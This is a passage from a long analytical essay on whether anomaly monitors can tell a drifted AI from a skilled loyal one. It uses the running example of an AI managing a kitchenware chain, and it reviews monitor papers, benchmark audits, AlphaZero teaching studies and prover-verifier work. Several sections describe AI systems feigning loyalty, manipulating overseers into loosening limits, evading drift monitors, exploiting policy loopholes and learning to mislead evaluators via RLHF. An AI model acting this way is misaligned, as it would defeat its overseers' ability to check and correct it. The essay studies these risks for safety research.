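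The main reason to expect every check to fail at a large enough gap is that a misaligned system could deliberately imitate an aligned one. Yudkowsky argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behavior to mislead people, even about how intelligent it is. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares testing such a system to giving a candidate for office power in a board game while he knows you are watching, which would not show you whether he would abuse real power.

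A drifting system that needed the owner's trust might therefore stay within budget and forecast honestly for years, and she would get good service during that time. The deception would harm her most if the system then did something she could not reverse, which is why irreversible harm is so important to the advice against handing over control.

Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he claims that they are not on course to learn how in time, and that they could not learn from a first failure that killed everyone.

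### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, supposes that a superintelligent system does what people ask. It would still probably have options that they could never have imagined and that fit their concepts badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't imagine, so he asks how ants could get humans to do what ants want, as ants understand it. He answers with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

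In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which are tasks an ant could understand. But they never study disease, and when the colonies start dying they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans are allowed to act more freely, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

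Tighter instructions prevent the farms but waste much of what humans could do. If humans may study the world but must act as they did before, they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. If they may only pass on information, they can't explain infection to an ant. If they may take only actions that ants recognize, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. In the sixth memoir, humans may change anything except what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They cover other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, but the ants can never leave, though they might have liked to.

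In the last memoir, a council tries to determine what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure that the council's question has a meaning, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand the offer.

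If Conitzer is right, the idea of a false positive has a problem, because it assumes that the organization either is or isn't serving its principals. Yudkowsky keeps that assumption but denies that the owner can discover which is true. On Conitzer's view, there may be no fact to discover, because the owner's wishes may not determine whether a plan serves her. Suppose a detector flags 100 plans, of which 60 serve her, 20 work against her, and 20 fall outside anything her wishes cover. It has raised 60 false positives, or 80 if someone decides that the unsettled plans serve her, and more data would not narrow that range.

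People can face a milder version of this. Imagine a shopkeeper in 1300 who tells his steward to keep the shop in the family. The steward invents the modern corporation, so that the heirs own all the shares while strangers make every decision. The shopkeeper's instruction doesn't settle whether the shop is still in the family. Unlike Conitzer's ants, he could learn what a corporation is and then decide, but he might be forming a new wish rather than reporting an old one.

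Conitzer's argument depends on a gap so large that people could not learn something important even with help. He accepts that many alignment researchers have more modest systems in mind. As some evidence of such limits, he notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But engineers use quantum theory to design lasers, so people can judge some of its results without that intuition. People may also still be able to judge parts of an option that fits human concepts badly. The owner can object to bankruptcy, just as ants can object to an anteater eating them without knowing what a farm is.

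Conitzer adds that people might feel more comfortable if there are objective facts about right and wrong, since a superintelligent system would probably find them. But such facts would not make the detector work, because the right plan might not serve the owner. Conitzer asks whether people would accept their own gradual extinction if it turned out to be right.

### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

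An organization might move too fast for its owner even if it were honest and she could understand its every decision. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's pace. Jack Clark of Anthropic explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that several working weeks pass for the company while the executive sleeps. The company can't wait, so with good intentions it develops procedures for bypassing the executive and takes over more and more of the decisions.

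Suppose the system running the kitchenware shops works at that speed and sends the owner one question for every hour of its own time. During her eight-hour day it runs for 400 of those hours and sends 400 questions. If she spends ten minutes on each, she can answer 48. She would naturally ask for the 48 most important, but the system would have to choose them. It would also wait more than eight hours of its own time for each answer.

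A factor of 50 is within the range that some developers expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow it down. Software teams already have a mild form of the problem. The blogger apenwarr describes AI producing code much faster than people can review it, and warns against giving up review. Some business writers favor less human involvement. In *No One Works Here*, Cheek argues for removing people from decisions that machines make better and faster.

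The owner can still examine some decisions, even if the system works too fast for her to examine them all. The lease will take days to negotiate however fast the system thinks, because the landlord is human. She could require her approval for all long leases and let the system change prices without it.

### Trust before handing over

Pessimists don't expect better monitors to solve the problem. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be built without destroying humanity. It also wants governments to create an "off switch", the legal and practical ability to shut down advanced AI projects. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends AI tools over autonomous systems that exceed human abilities. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence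 until 2040. In that scenario, researchers work cautiously on alignment for a decade while people keep the process reversible.

The equivalent advice for the owner is to have humans make strategic decisions until she has grounds for trusting the system that don't depend on judging its plans. *High level hopes for AI alignment* recounts an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell a good business plan from a bad one, but would be able to after growing up. The owner can't catch up with the system that way. She would need something like a tested theory of how training shapes a system's goals, and MIRI says researchers are nowhere near having one.

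Aguirre does allow for one technical route, in which developers might be able to keep control of formally verified systems if they built them with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

### When the gap grows slowly

Critics of the pessimistic view doubt that people will ever have to judge a vastly superior system unaided. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects models to improve step by step. People would first align or control a system somewhat weaker than themselves, then use it to help with the next one, and so on.

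Some organizations are already at an early stage of this. Fortune reported in September 2026 that agents at OpenAI handle much of the troubleshooting that researchers used to take to colleagues. The company says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The owner could likewise expand her system's authority while she and an older, trusted system can still judge most of its work.

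A chain of such steps can still fail. If each of 20 handovers independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving loyalty, the whole chain has an 82 percent chance. At 95 percent per handover, the chance falls to 36 percent. A later system might repair an earlier mistake, or one that has itself drifted might hide it.

A pessimist in the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that the speed of the transition doesn't matter. Whether it takes a day or a decade, at some point the systems become too strong for people to correct, and all the tests came before that point. The optimist agrees that the risk is real, but asks why anyone should be sure it is high. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano taking a similar position. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but doesn't agree that earlier experiments and failures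 can teach them nothing about it.

Failing on the first critical try is also less final for a retailer than for humanity. If the owner's system betrays her, she may lose forty shops, but courts can investigate and other owners can learn from the case. An armed military unit is closer to the situation Yudkowsky fears.

### Refusing whole classes of action

The owner can also refuse whole classes of action without judging each one. She might forbid leases longer than a year, loans secured on the shops, and any change to the system's own permissions. The first rule would block the nine-year warehouse lease, whether or not the warehouse is a good idea or she can follow the reasons for it.

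A list of forbidden actions will miss whatever she can't imagine, as the ants' instructions missed anteater farms. She can avoid that by listing what the system may do and refusing everything else. This works even in Conitzer's unsettled cases, because she can refuse a plan without deciding whether it would have served her. But she would also refuse the equivalent of the antifungal drug, which the ants badly needed and could never have put on a list.

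Permitted actions can also combine into something the owner would have refused. Conitzer points out that humans allowed only to redirect ants might steer them toward anteaters for the satisfaction of killing the anteaters at the last moment. A shorter list of permitted actions allows fewer such combinations, but it also gives the owner less reason to use a superhuman planner.

The system might also talk the owner into lengthening the list. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AI to get around its restrictions by manipulating the people in charge of them. The owner could have her bank enforce the spending limits and require a second person's consent to any change, so that the system would have to persuade someone besides her.

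## Does distance from normal behavior separate drift from skill?

The owner of the kitchenware shops still has an alert from her anomaly detector. How much it should worry her depends on how often loyal organizations set off the same alert, and that depends on what the detector measures.

### From a log to a flag

A drift monitor starts with a log of the system's actions, such as orders, payments and price changes. Software reduces the log to features, which are numbers it can compare from week to week. The simplest features are the shares of each type of action. The baseline is the set of shares in a normal week, which might be 98 percent routine actions, 1 percent early payments to suppliers, and 1 percent deletions of old records.

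This week, early payments rise to 6 percent and routine actions fall to 93 percent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the gap, averages the two sets of shares and measures how poorly that average describes each. It is 0 for identical weeks and 1 for weeks with no type of action in common. For this week, it is about 0.015.

That number means little until the owner knows how much normal weeks vary. She can measure the distance of each past week from the baseline and set the threshold so that only one normal week in twenty would cross it.

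Suppose instead that early payments had stayed at 1 percent and deleted records had risen to 6 percent. The distance would still be 0.015, because the formula measures only how far the shares moved, regardless of what the actions were.

### Ten thousand firms

An invented example shows how strongly a flag indicates drift. Of 10,000 AI-run firms, 100 have drifted. A monitor gives firms higher scores the further they are from normal behavior, and it flags every score above 2. Loyal firms' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while drifted firms' scores follow the same curve centered on 2.

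It flags 50 of the drifted firms and about 225 of the loyal ones. A drifted firm is about 22 times as likely to be flagged as a loyal one (a likelihood ratio of 22), but drift is so rare that only 18 percent of the flagged firms have drifted. The flags are still useful, because an investigator who examined the roughly 275 flagged firms would find half of all the drifted ones.

Now suppose the loyal firms become better strategists, and their new strategies raise their average score to 1.5. The monitor now flags 31 percent of them, more than 3,000 firms. The ratio falls to 1.6, and a flagged firm has a 1.6 percent chance of having drifted, compared with the 1 percent the owner would have guessed without a monitor.

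| Average score, loyal firms | Average score, drifted firms | Threshold | Loyal firms flagged | Drifted firms flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged firm has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 31% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.3% | 7% | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 31% | 93% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 | 18% |

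Raising the threshold to 3.5 brings false positives back to their old level, but the monitor then misses 93 of the 100 drifted firms. If the drifted firms have gained skill too and now average 3.5, a monitor that used loyal, skilled firms as its baseline would measure the original gap of 2 between the groups, and a flagged firm would again have an 18 percent chance of having drifted.

Loyal firms could be the stranger ones, though. If skill moved loyal firms to an average of 3 while drifted firms stayed at 2, perhaps because the drifted firms were imitating ordinary companies, the monitor would flag 84 percent of the loyal firms and 50 percent of the drifted ones, making a flag mild evidence of loyalty.

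### Finding loyal, skilled peers

To build the better baseline, the owner needs a group of firms that are both skilled and loyal, but she bought the monitor to find out which firms are loyal. If a fifth of the firms she picks have drifted, the group's average score rises to 1.9 and its scores spread out. A threshold two standard deviations above that average is about 4.5, and the monitor then catches 17 percent of drifted firms instead of 50 percent.

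The peers may also have drifted together. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail at the same time for the same reason. If every retailer's system runs on a model that training has biased toward size, oversized warehouses will look normal. A very good strategy may also have no peers to compare it with. No other kitchenware chain has a refrigerated warehouse, which could be why the idea is profitable.

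She could compare the system with its own past instead. Richard and colleagues describe a frozen twin, a copy of the system as it was when its owner accepted it. Testers give the twin a sample of the live system's inputs. If the twin would not have leased the warehouse, something the live system has picked up since then probably explains the lease. Testers can also alter items in the system's memory and see whether the decision changes. That might show the owner that the lease depends on a report about restaurant demand, but it wouldn't show whether acting on the report was good for her.

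In the paper's military version of her problem, a system reorders a headquarters' priorities either because new intelligence has come in or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two cases look the same from outside. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that testers have no accepted criterion for telling justified adaptation from drift.

### What the published monitors were tested on

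Several recent monitors come from people who work on risk in banking. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate baseline for each goal an agent declares, to try to avoid punishing legitimate change. An agent that moves from analyzing data to configuring a system can be judged against a baseline for configuration. MI9 accepts a declared change of goal only if the agent's behavior fits it.

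This should prevent false alarms when the task changes. It doesn't help in the warehouse example, because the owner's system pursues the same goal in a different way, and MI9 treats a change of behavior under an unchanged goal as a sign of drift.

A language model wrote the 1,033 test scenarios, with violations built into them. MI9 detected 99.81 percent of the violations, and two combinations of existing tools detected 93.98 and 68.52 percent. Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0121 percent, which they define as the share of detections that were wrong. The usual rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. If a test contained 1,000 violations and five harmless novel strategies, a monitor that flagged everything would have a false-positive rate of about 0.5 percent by their definition and 100 percent by the usual one. Wang and colleagues report no results for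 a loyal agent that had found a new strategy.

Baselines also go out of date. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes a monitor called AMDM that continually updates its baseline. It tracks about 15 metrics under five headings, including efficiency, safety and economic impact. It flags a jump under one heading or an unusual combination, such as a rise in efficiency with a fall in safety. For combinations it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger when it breaks the metrics' usual correlations.

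In simulations, AMDM detected goal drift after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and cut the false-positive rate from 4.5 to 0.9 percent. When it was set to catch 95 percent of all anomalies, its false-positive rate rose to 7.5 percent. At that setting, if 1 percent of cases were anomalous, about one flag in nine would be correct.

Constantly updating the norm can hide drift. With Shukla's default setting, the norm under each heading closes a quarter of its remaining gap from current behavior at every step, so a lasting change is barely detectable after ten steps. Flags under that heading would soon stop for both a loyal system that had settled into a new strategy and a system that had drifted.

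Shukla injected four kinds of anomaly into the simulation, but no new behavior that was still aligned. One kind was a sudden rise in tool use. A new strategy could easily cause the same rise, and the simulation would have scored it as a fault. Shukla also ran AMDM on two weeks of logs from a real office assistant, in which two people had marked the anomalies. They agreed well with each other, but they could both have marked behavior as anomalous only because it was new.

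### Ninety percent of normal agents

A monitor can flag many loyal agents even when none has done anything new. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes monitoring an agent's written reasoning. Software converts each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar content lie close together. The baseline, or "Golden Path", is the average of a set of approved records, with at least 500 required for the agents that matter most. The monitor compares this baseline with the average of the latest 100 records.

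Comparing halves of the 500 approved records would set the threshold too low. With this method, an engineer would repeatedly split the records in half, measure the distance between the halves, and take the level that only 5 percent of those distances exceed. The variance of the distance between two averages grows with 1/*n* + 1/*m*, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of records behind them. That sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 records, but 0.012 when the monitor compares 100 records with all 500. In simulation, the monitor flagged about 90 percent of normal top-tier agents with this threshold, instead of the intended 5 percent.

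When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold with samples of the right sizes, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven they had altered. The agents were sets of artificial numbers, and the alteration was large enough to put every altered agent at three or more times the threshold.

Narayanan and Nagaraj recognize that a new but correct line of reasoning could set off the monitor, and they respond in two stages. A small excess over the threshold sends a sample of the reasoning to a human reviewer. An excess of more than 50 percent takes the agent offline and blocks the agents that depend on it, so a very unusual strategy doesn't get the review that a slightly unusual one does. They did not simulate a loyal agent with a new way of reasoning, so nobody knows how often the second stage would shut down such an agent.

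### A warning that came 65 steps early

The best argument for measuring distance comes from a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander. It models a population of agents that choose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. In half the runs, nothing changed. In the others, the agents reshuffled their harmless actions for 70 steps, then began to take the prohibited one more and more often.

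One monitor measured the distance from expected behavior with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and another counted prohibited actions. The researchers set both to raise false alarms in at most 5 percent of the unchanged runs. The distance monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the counter. If drift in real organizations begins with harmless-looking changes in behavior, an owner who watches only for forbidden acts will lose most of her time to respond.

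But in this simulation, loyal agents never reshuffled their actions, so a reshuffle always meant that a violation was coming. Suppose instead that every drifting firm reshuffles its actions and so does one loyal firm in ten. If 1 percent of firms were drifting, a firm that reshuffled would have about a 9 percent chance of being one of them. If all loyal firms reshuffled too, a reshuffle would not help identify drift at all. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that they constructed the two phases deliberately. They also say that their distance measure can react to harmless change and can miss harm that leaves the overall proportions of actions unchanged.

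None of the four published tests includes results for a loyal agent with a novel strategy. Their low false-positive rates come from agents that behaved as usual.

### Correct work that the test marked wrong

AI benchmarks offer some evidence of what happens when a capable system does something a check's designers did not expect. Benchmarks compare work with an expected answer instead of a statistical baseline, but they can penalize unfamiliar solutions in much the same way.

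In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described a case from τ²-bench, a test in which models serve simulated customers. A distressed customer wanted to change his flights, but the airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets like his. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy let any passenger pay to change cabin, and that tickets in other cabins could be changed. It proposed upgrading him first and then moving his flights, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

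Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that in other contexts a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking. The model's system card, which documents Anthropic's testing, lists the behavior under the heading "Policy loophole discovery". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the card's report that the workaround disappeared once the policy included a statement that it was intended to rule out every path to a change.

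Everyone involved could read and follow every step of the plan. The disagreement was about what the airline wanted, and a better measure of distance would not have resolved it. The fix suggests that when a plan puzzles the owner, she could state her purpose more fully and see whether the system still proposes the plan. But a drifting system might withdraw it just to keep her trust.

Errors of this kind can also be common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, and a model's code must pass hidden tests to count as a solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests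 required details that were missing from the task description. For example, one task asked for a program to read a certain kind of annotation in code, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed.

OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. The flaws still account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If a model fails 300 of the 500 problems, including the 82 flawed ones, the flaws account for about a quarter of its failures, but if a better model fails only 100, including the same 82, they account for about four fifths. Some models could pass flawed tests because they had seen the original human fix in training, so scores partly depended on how closely a model's fix resembled the human one.

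OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others were too weak and let incomplete work through. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks. If specialists make both mistakes in software, where they can run the code to see whether it works, a monitor of business strategy will probably make them more often.

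### Which way the behavior moved

The distance from normal behavior would be the same whether 5 percent of the actions in the owner's log shifted to early payments or to deleting records. She would care much more about the deletions, because they reduce what she can find out later. So she could look at the direction of a change as well as its size, and ask whether it makes the organization's actions harder for her to see, reverse, or stop.

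Signs like these can be detected without a record of normal strategy. MI9 checks for some of them alongside its drift monitor. One rule requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, and others limit which permissions one agent may pass to another. A transfer without approval breaks the rule no matter how good the strategy behind it is.

Checking for concealment could help separate drift from skill. Suppose 30 percent of drifted firms hide something important from their owners, and 1 percent of loyal firms do, perhaps through a fault in their reporting. The likelihood ratio is then 30, so discovering concealment raises the chance of drift from 1 percent to 23 percent. If loyal firms become more skilled, the ratio should stay near 30, because being better at strategy gives a loyal system little reason to hide things from its owner. These figures are invented too, and none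 of the published tests measured how often loyal systems show such signs.

Loss of reversibility is a weaker sign of drift than concealment. The nine-year lease makes the owner's position harder to undo, but many good strategies require commitment, and a landlord may offer a much better price for a long term. If half of loyal, skilled firms and 80 percent of drifted ones make such commitments, drifted firms are only 1.6 times as likely to make them, so the sign is no better than the distance flag in the example. Loss of control is a stronger sign than loss of reversibility but weaker than concealment. A loyal system might ask for more authority so it can act faster, but it has no obvious reason to take it without asking.

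Monitoring the direction of behavior can also miss drift. In the Santander simulation, the monitor that counted prohibited actions could not react until the agents took one, and it could count only actions that someone had thought to prohibit. A system that expects its owner to look for concealment can also drift openly, keeping complete records that she has no time to read.

Investigators could use distance from normal behavior to decide when to open an inquiry, and the direction of the change to decide its outcome. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) outlines a similar process. In its example, a customer-support agent has started giving partial refunds and goodwill gestures that please customers but depart from company guidelines. Operators would replay the interactions in which the habit formed, then test a copy of the agent on unfamiliar refund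 cases in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The paper includes no experiment. Each inquiry also takes resources, and in the example with skilled loyal firms, investigators would have to open more than 3,000 inquiries to find 50 firms that had drifted.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing comparison is between loyal and drifted organizations that have both adopted novel strategies, and the agents have to find those strategies themselves. If researchers instead added loyal reshuffles to the Santander simulation, the distance monitor would flag them as it flags the others, and the likelihood ratio would only reflect how many the researchers had added.

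Researchers could build a simulated retail market and train some agents to increase the owner's long-run profit and others to increase the size of her company. Half the markets would include an opportunity that no earlier firm had used, such as a profitable trade in cold storage. That would give the researchers loyal and drifted firms with both ordinary and novel strategies. The simulator would record how much each firm ultimately earned its owner, so they could check which firms had served her. They would calibrate the monitors on loyal firms with ordinary strategies and fix the thresholds before seeing the others.

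The researchers should report the likelihood ratio among firms with novel strategies. Two hundred loyal and two hundred drifted firms would be enough to distinguish flag rates of 31 and 50 percent, since the difference would be about four times its standard error. The researchers could also pair loyal and drifted firms that are equally far from the baseline. Distance can't distinguish the two firms in a pair, so any success in telling them apart would have to come from the direction in which they differ from the baseline.

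They should then repeat the experiment with more capable agents. If the ratio stays near 22, the owner can keep trusting her detector as her system improves, and the worry about punishing skill is overblown. If it falls toward 1, the detector will be least useful when the system is most capable. Some of the drifted agents should know what the monitors look for, because concealment is much easier to catch in an agent that doesn't expect anyone to check. Even then, drift that researchers plant in a simulator may be easier to spot than drift that develops in a real company over several years.

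## Can novel strategies be explained to the people they serve?

The more her system can teach the owner of the kitchenware shops, the less she loses under the legibility rule. If a month of lessons would let her judge the plan for the refrigerated warehouse, the rule delays that plan by a month, but if no lessons would help, the rule blocks every plan of that kind. The best evidence that people can learn from a much stronger planner comes from chess and Go.

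### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another, and represented each concept as a vector of weights on the numbers the network computes for a position.

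To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. If *z*⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers along the chosen line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one, they looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Such a vector picks out something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected ones. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.

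Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. This teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Then they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. At those rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

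Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without anyone naming or describing the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
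| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so the detour, which looks like a wasted move, let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players learn to avoid that trade, and here it loses without the detour.

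Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That made sense in chess, because everyone knew AlphaZero was trying to win. The owner could learn to predict her system's choices equally well and still not know whether they served her.

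Some of a program's knowledge is easier to share because people already have it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in the network, though it was not trained on human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for another model, which plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. An explanation in familiar terms may therefore leave out much of what makes a strategy good.

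### How professional Go changed

In Go, people have had years to learn from superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move KataGo would have played. By this measure, human play changed little for 66 years, then improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

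They also identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game on record. Before superhuman AI, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterward, the gap was only 0.09 points, because ordinary moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11. So until 2016, people had some reason to treat an unprecedented human move as a probable mistake, but a few years later they had almost none.

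The professionals probably learned something more general from the programs than a set of moves to memorize. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of openings have left all known sequences by move 21. Play even improved immediately after an opponent strayed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would have been useless. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes of the improvement, but its timing after such a long flat period makes AI the most likely one.

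### Why the owner is in a harder position

The Go professionals could see how games ended, and they could have a program evaluate any alternative move in seconds. They were learning mostly in hindsight. Even Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 only after the stone was on the board. The owner, by contrast, has to decide on the lease before anything has happened. Once the warehouse has made money, she will find it easy to accept an explanation for its success, including one that attributes a lucky result to planning.

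The grandmasters' last set of puzzles was closer to her problem because they had not seen the answers. Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions to earlier puzzles, these players, among the best in the world, found its move less than half the time.

Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked chess players, partly because such players can learn a new idea from a few examples. Neither study tested beginners, and most owners and board members are closer to beginners in much of what their organizations do. A board could send a refrigeration engineer to learn from the system, but it would then have to trust the engineer's account.

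The owner knows her customers, so she might quickly learn a new way of grouping them, even if she couldn't follow the economics of cold storage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI teacher work out what each person already knows and adapt its lessons accordingly. That should help her learn, but the same knowledge would also help a system whose only aim was to get her signature.

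### The price of an answer people can check

Even people willing to study a strategy may have to accept worse plans to get clearer ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured this tradeoff on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first rewarded a language model only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, made more mistakes and took longer than they had with the model's earlier work.

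The researchers then set up a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the sneaky prover's latest ones.

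Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60 and 80 percent, respectively.

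Whether an owner should choose plans she can understand over opaque ones that are more often good depends on how much a bad plan loses. Suppose she can choose between 100 opaque plans, of which 80 are good, and 100 clear ones, of which 60 are good. A good plan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $3,000. If she carries out all the opaque plans, she makes $20,000. If she correctly judges 90% of the good clear plans and 90% of the bad ones, she carries out 54 good plans and 4 bad ones and makes $42,000. But if a bad plan loses only $1,000, she makes $60,000 from the opaque plans and $50,000 from the clear ones.

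Kim and Lee found a way to make solutions checkable while avoiding most of the loss in accuracy. One model solves the problem as well as it can, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. On their test, 57.0 percent of the first model's answers were correct, compared with 56.9 percent after rewriting. A single model that they trained using roughly Kirchner's method got 22.3 percent. They suggest that part of that gap may be because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

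The translator is less useful to the owner than these figures suggest. To train it, Kim and Lee rewarded convincing proofs when the solver was right and penalized them when it was wrong, so they needed an answer key, which the owner doesn't have for nine-year leases. A translation also may not include the solver's real reasons. That doesn't matter in arithmetic, where a sound proof shows that the answer is right however the solver reached it. But if a second model writes the case for the warehouse after the decision, that case could be the kind of invented justification that Nguyen warns about.

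More recent work on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, suggests that this reasoning doesn't always become harder to follow as models become more skilled. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak and inconsistent link between a model's ability and how easily others can monitor its reasoning. As one small model improved, its math reasoning became easier to monitor, while a second model showed the opposite pattern. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. The choice of method clearly affected how legible the reasoning was for Llama and Gemma models, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

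### Explanations that persuade without informing

A system that needs the owner's approval can also get it for a bad plan by arguing persuasively. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can happen without anyone intending it. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model giving the ratings in their place.

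In the reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. After training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more likely to be correct, and the evaluators became much worse at catching mistakes.

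| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

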